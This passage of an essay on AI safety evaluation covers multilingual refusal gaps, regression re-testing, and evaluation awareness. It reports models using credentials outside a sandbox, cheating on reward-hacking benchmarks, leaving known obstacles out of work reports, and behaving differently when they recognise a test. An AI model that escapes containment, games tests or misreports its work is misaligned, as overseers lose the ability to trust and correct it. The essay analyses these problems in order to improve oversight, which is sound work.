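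In medicine, for example, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on people with light skin. The calibration was sound for those people, but a 2020 study found that the devices failed to detect dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Hospitals had used the devices for decades by then, and researchers had documented the effect years earlier.

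Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, using 75 harmful requests from HarmBench in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, for a total of 35 out of 375 translated requests. Of these 35 answers, 24 were to translations of the 25 requests that include a passage of context, and 11 were to translations of the 50 plain ones.

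This is decent evidence that English results can be too optimistic, but a small model graded the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. Gaikwad's significance test also treats the 375 prompts as independent, although they are the same 75 requests five times over. And 75 English answers without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 4%.

The experiment also doesn't test the main claim, that lists omit whole kinds of harm. Every harm in it was already on HarmBench's list and only the language was new, so it shows that refusals transfer badly between languages. Supporting the main claim requires finding harms that aren't on the lists, as *XL-SafetyBench* did with Korean deposit fraud. The models in that study refused the local crimes about as often as the common ones, which suggests that a harm's absence from a list doesn't always mean models lack a safeguard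 against it.

Gaikwad accepts that it helps when developers learn about missing harms from users and fix them in the next model, but points out that databases of AI incidents draw mostly on news in English. A patient in Mombasa who gets bad advice in Swahili is unlikely to appear in one. Gaikwad wants the makers of each benchmark to state which languages, countries and settings it leaves out, which would take very little effort.

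### Limiting use to what reviewers have checked

If reviewers can't test every use of a model, its developer can restrict how the model is used. Anthropic does a version of this with its most capable models. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

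When Fable's filters block a request, an older model answers it (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Reviewers then have to check the filters as well as Fable and the older model, and a filter that detects a dangerous question in English may miss it in Amharic. Filters also block harmless work. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and considers the safeguards equally robust, so many of the earlier blocks were presumably unnecessary.

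Fable allows everything except a few dangerous areas. The clinic could instead allow only what its reviewers have checked, such as questions about skin, in English or Swahili, typed or with a photograph, with the booking tool. That is 1 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 cells instead of 10,800. This is the easiest way to make review manageable, and it's probably the right one for a clinic. But the app would turn away a mother who asks about her child's cough, and she may then ask a general chatbot that nobody has checked for this use.

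The restriction also has to work. The makers of AI Dungeon intended it as a fantasy game, but its model would discuss anything. Software can reliably withhold a tool or reject a photograph, but deciding whether a message is "about skin" takes judgement, and a patient may start by asking about a rash and end by asking about her heart tablets.

### Re-testing a successor

Programmers check a new version of their software with *regression testing*, which means rerunning the tests that the old version passed. Any test that now fails is a regression. OpenAI does this with its fixed evaluations, which it tracks from one model generation to the next.

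Re-running every old test takes a lot of work if people have to judge the results, so testers often re-run only some of them. Under the pairwise plan with 300 cases, a new model that adds a 21st language requires 15 new cases. Repeating all the old cases as well would bring the total to 315, while re-checking 10% of them would bring it to 45.

Re-checking only 30 of the 300 cases saves a lot of work but can miss many failures. If the reviewers chose the 30 at random and all of them pass, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 28 of the 300 have gone wrong. A change that breaks a fifth of all cases has about a one in a thousand chance of being missed. A fault in a single combination, such as Swahili with the booking tool, has a 90% chance of being missed. A small re-check is therefore suited to detecting broad changes of disposition, like the spreading misalignment in the fine-tuning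 experiments, but is nearly useless for detecting interaction failures.

The gaps also accumulate. If reviewers draw a fresh random tenth for each new model, after seven generations about 48% of the original cases will not have been run since the first one. Rotating through the cases is better because every case comes up at least once in ten generations. If a new generation arrives every three months, a full rotation still takes two and a half years.

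A programmer who changes one module of an ordinary program can run only the tests that use that module, because the rest of the code is the same as before. Retraining a model can change every weight, so reviewers can't work out from the model's structure which tests they can skip.

They need some other reason, and the most direct one is experience. Suppose the reviewers run all 300 cases on one successor and find that three old passes have become failures. A 10% re-check of the next model then looks reasonable, at least if the developer trained it in much the same way, but it wouldn't if 40 had become failures. One transition is weak evidence about the next, so the reviewers would still want to repeat the full comparison from time to time.

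Recent releases suggest that behaviour can change considerably between versions of a model. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep a model isolated. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is a large improvement, but a reviewer who applied the Mythos 5 figure to Mythos 5.2 would have overestimated the rate by a factor of more than ten.

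Other changes improve some behaviours and worsen others. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is broadly comparable to Opus 5 on its standard safety evaluations. In longer conversations, however, its safety improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. A team that re-checked only biological weapons, the most severe of these harms, would have reported progress. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI noticed the GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted what they refuse. The same models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports on finished work.

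Even models released close together can behave differently. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon within a week of each other, but on Gray Swan's reward hacking benchmark, Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Neon in 8.0%.

### Carrying over a verdict

Developers sometimes carry over a conclusion from an earlier model instead of individual test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance beyond the company's most capable one, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 makes a similar comparison. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares it with Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning traits. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also makes an allowance for models similar to one already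 judged safe.

It is sensible to assume that a new model has the dangerous capabilities found in similar models, but to require new tests before assuming that it lacks the ones they lack. Thezvi describes in *Claude Opus 5* how Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having crossed the danger thresholds that earlier models crossed, and as falling short of those that the comparable Mythos model didn't reach. If the first judgement is wrong, the developer has applied safeguards it didn't need, but if the second is wrong, it has released a dangerous model without them.

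A less capable model can also behave badly. For example, a model that can't design a weapon can still lie to patients. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, which didn't advance the capability frontier, posed a very low alignment risk, but a higher one than earlier Sonnet models.

When a model is cleared by comparison with an earlier one, that clearance is only as reliable as the earlier model's assessment. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Any model cleared in July by comparison with Fable 5 deserved another review at that point. Small differences can also add up across successive models. If each model only has to be within two points of the one before, the sixth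 can be ten points worse than the first without any model failing its comparison.

Developers also have to say which model they mean. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as its main baseline because no GPT-5.3 Thinking exists. The evaluator METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing a stronger version is more likely to overstate the released model's dangerous abilities than understate them. It provides weaker evidence about conduct, which can change late in training, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.1.

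When AI does much of the work of building and testing its successor, the review of the new model is no longer independent of the review of the old one. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* warns that models used this way will pass on their blind spots. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is, but it deserves to be taken seriously. If the old model can't recognise a bad answer in Telugu and developers use it to grade the new model's answers, the new model will appear to have no problem in Telugu.

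### Tests that the model recognises

Every calculation so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does with patients. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption, and more tests of the same kind don't help. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognised 80% of them as tests. If its behaviour in those shows nothing about real use, only the other 600 count, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. Reviewers also don't know which 600 count, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

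Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in comparable situations from real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the obvious fear, that models behave better when they know someone is watching. In 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested.

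A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that took it for a test of resisting planted instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick and ignored it. These are only correlations, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it substantially.

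The test and the real cases matched only approximately, and six models from one company is a small sample. Still, OpenAI reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so reviewers could use the test to rank the models, but not to estimate a failure rate. Even ranking a successor needs care, because the gap between test and real-use results varies by 27 points between models. That variation could hide a real improvement or make one appear where there is none.

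OpenAI says that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses and artificial-looking obstacles, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look fake to the next. Regression tests can therefore become less useful even if the model's behaviour stays the same. OpenAI's simulations with real conversations have the same weakness when the invented tool responses don't quite fit the conversation.

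peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a striking change between two versions of one model. In an environment that tempted models to cheat, Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs, and in 53% when a line in the prompt described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.2, the same line cut cheating from 34% to 7%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It does fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding, since the added line hinted at what the test measured. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other traps, yet it still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. A reviewer with only the traps would have thought the cheating was nearly solved.

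Reviewers would miss some faults even if the model never recognised a test. Suppose the clinic's model recommends a specialist whenever a patient needs one, and each recommendation is defensible, but it nearly always sends Swahili speakers to the cheaper hospital. Judges who grade one answer at a time would pass every answer. Only somebody who compared several hundred conversations would notice the pattern. To catch it, reviewers have to run matched cases, such as the same rash described in two languages, and compare the answers.

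Developers accept that models' awareness of being tested is a problem. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It therefore also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testers and studies of the models' internals. OpenAI's answer is to make its tests more realistic, keep checking them against real use, and combine them with monitoring and auditor agents. For Astra, it monitors all external use that involves tools. Monitoring avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it finds a failure only after the model has acted, and only if the monitor recognises it.

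Giving outsiders access to training details could help too. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see training data, unfinished versions of models and monitoring systems, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.
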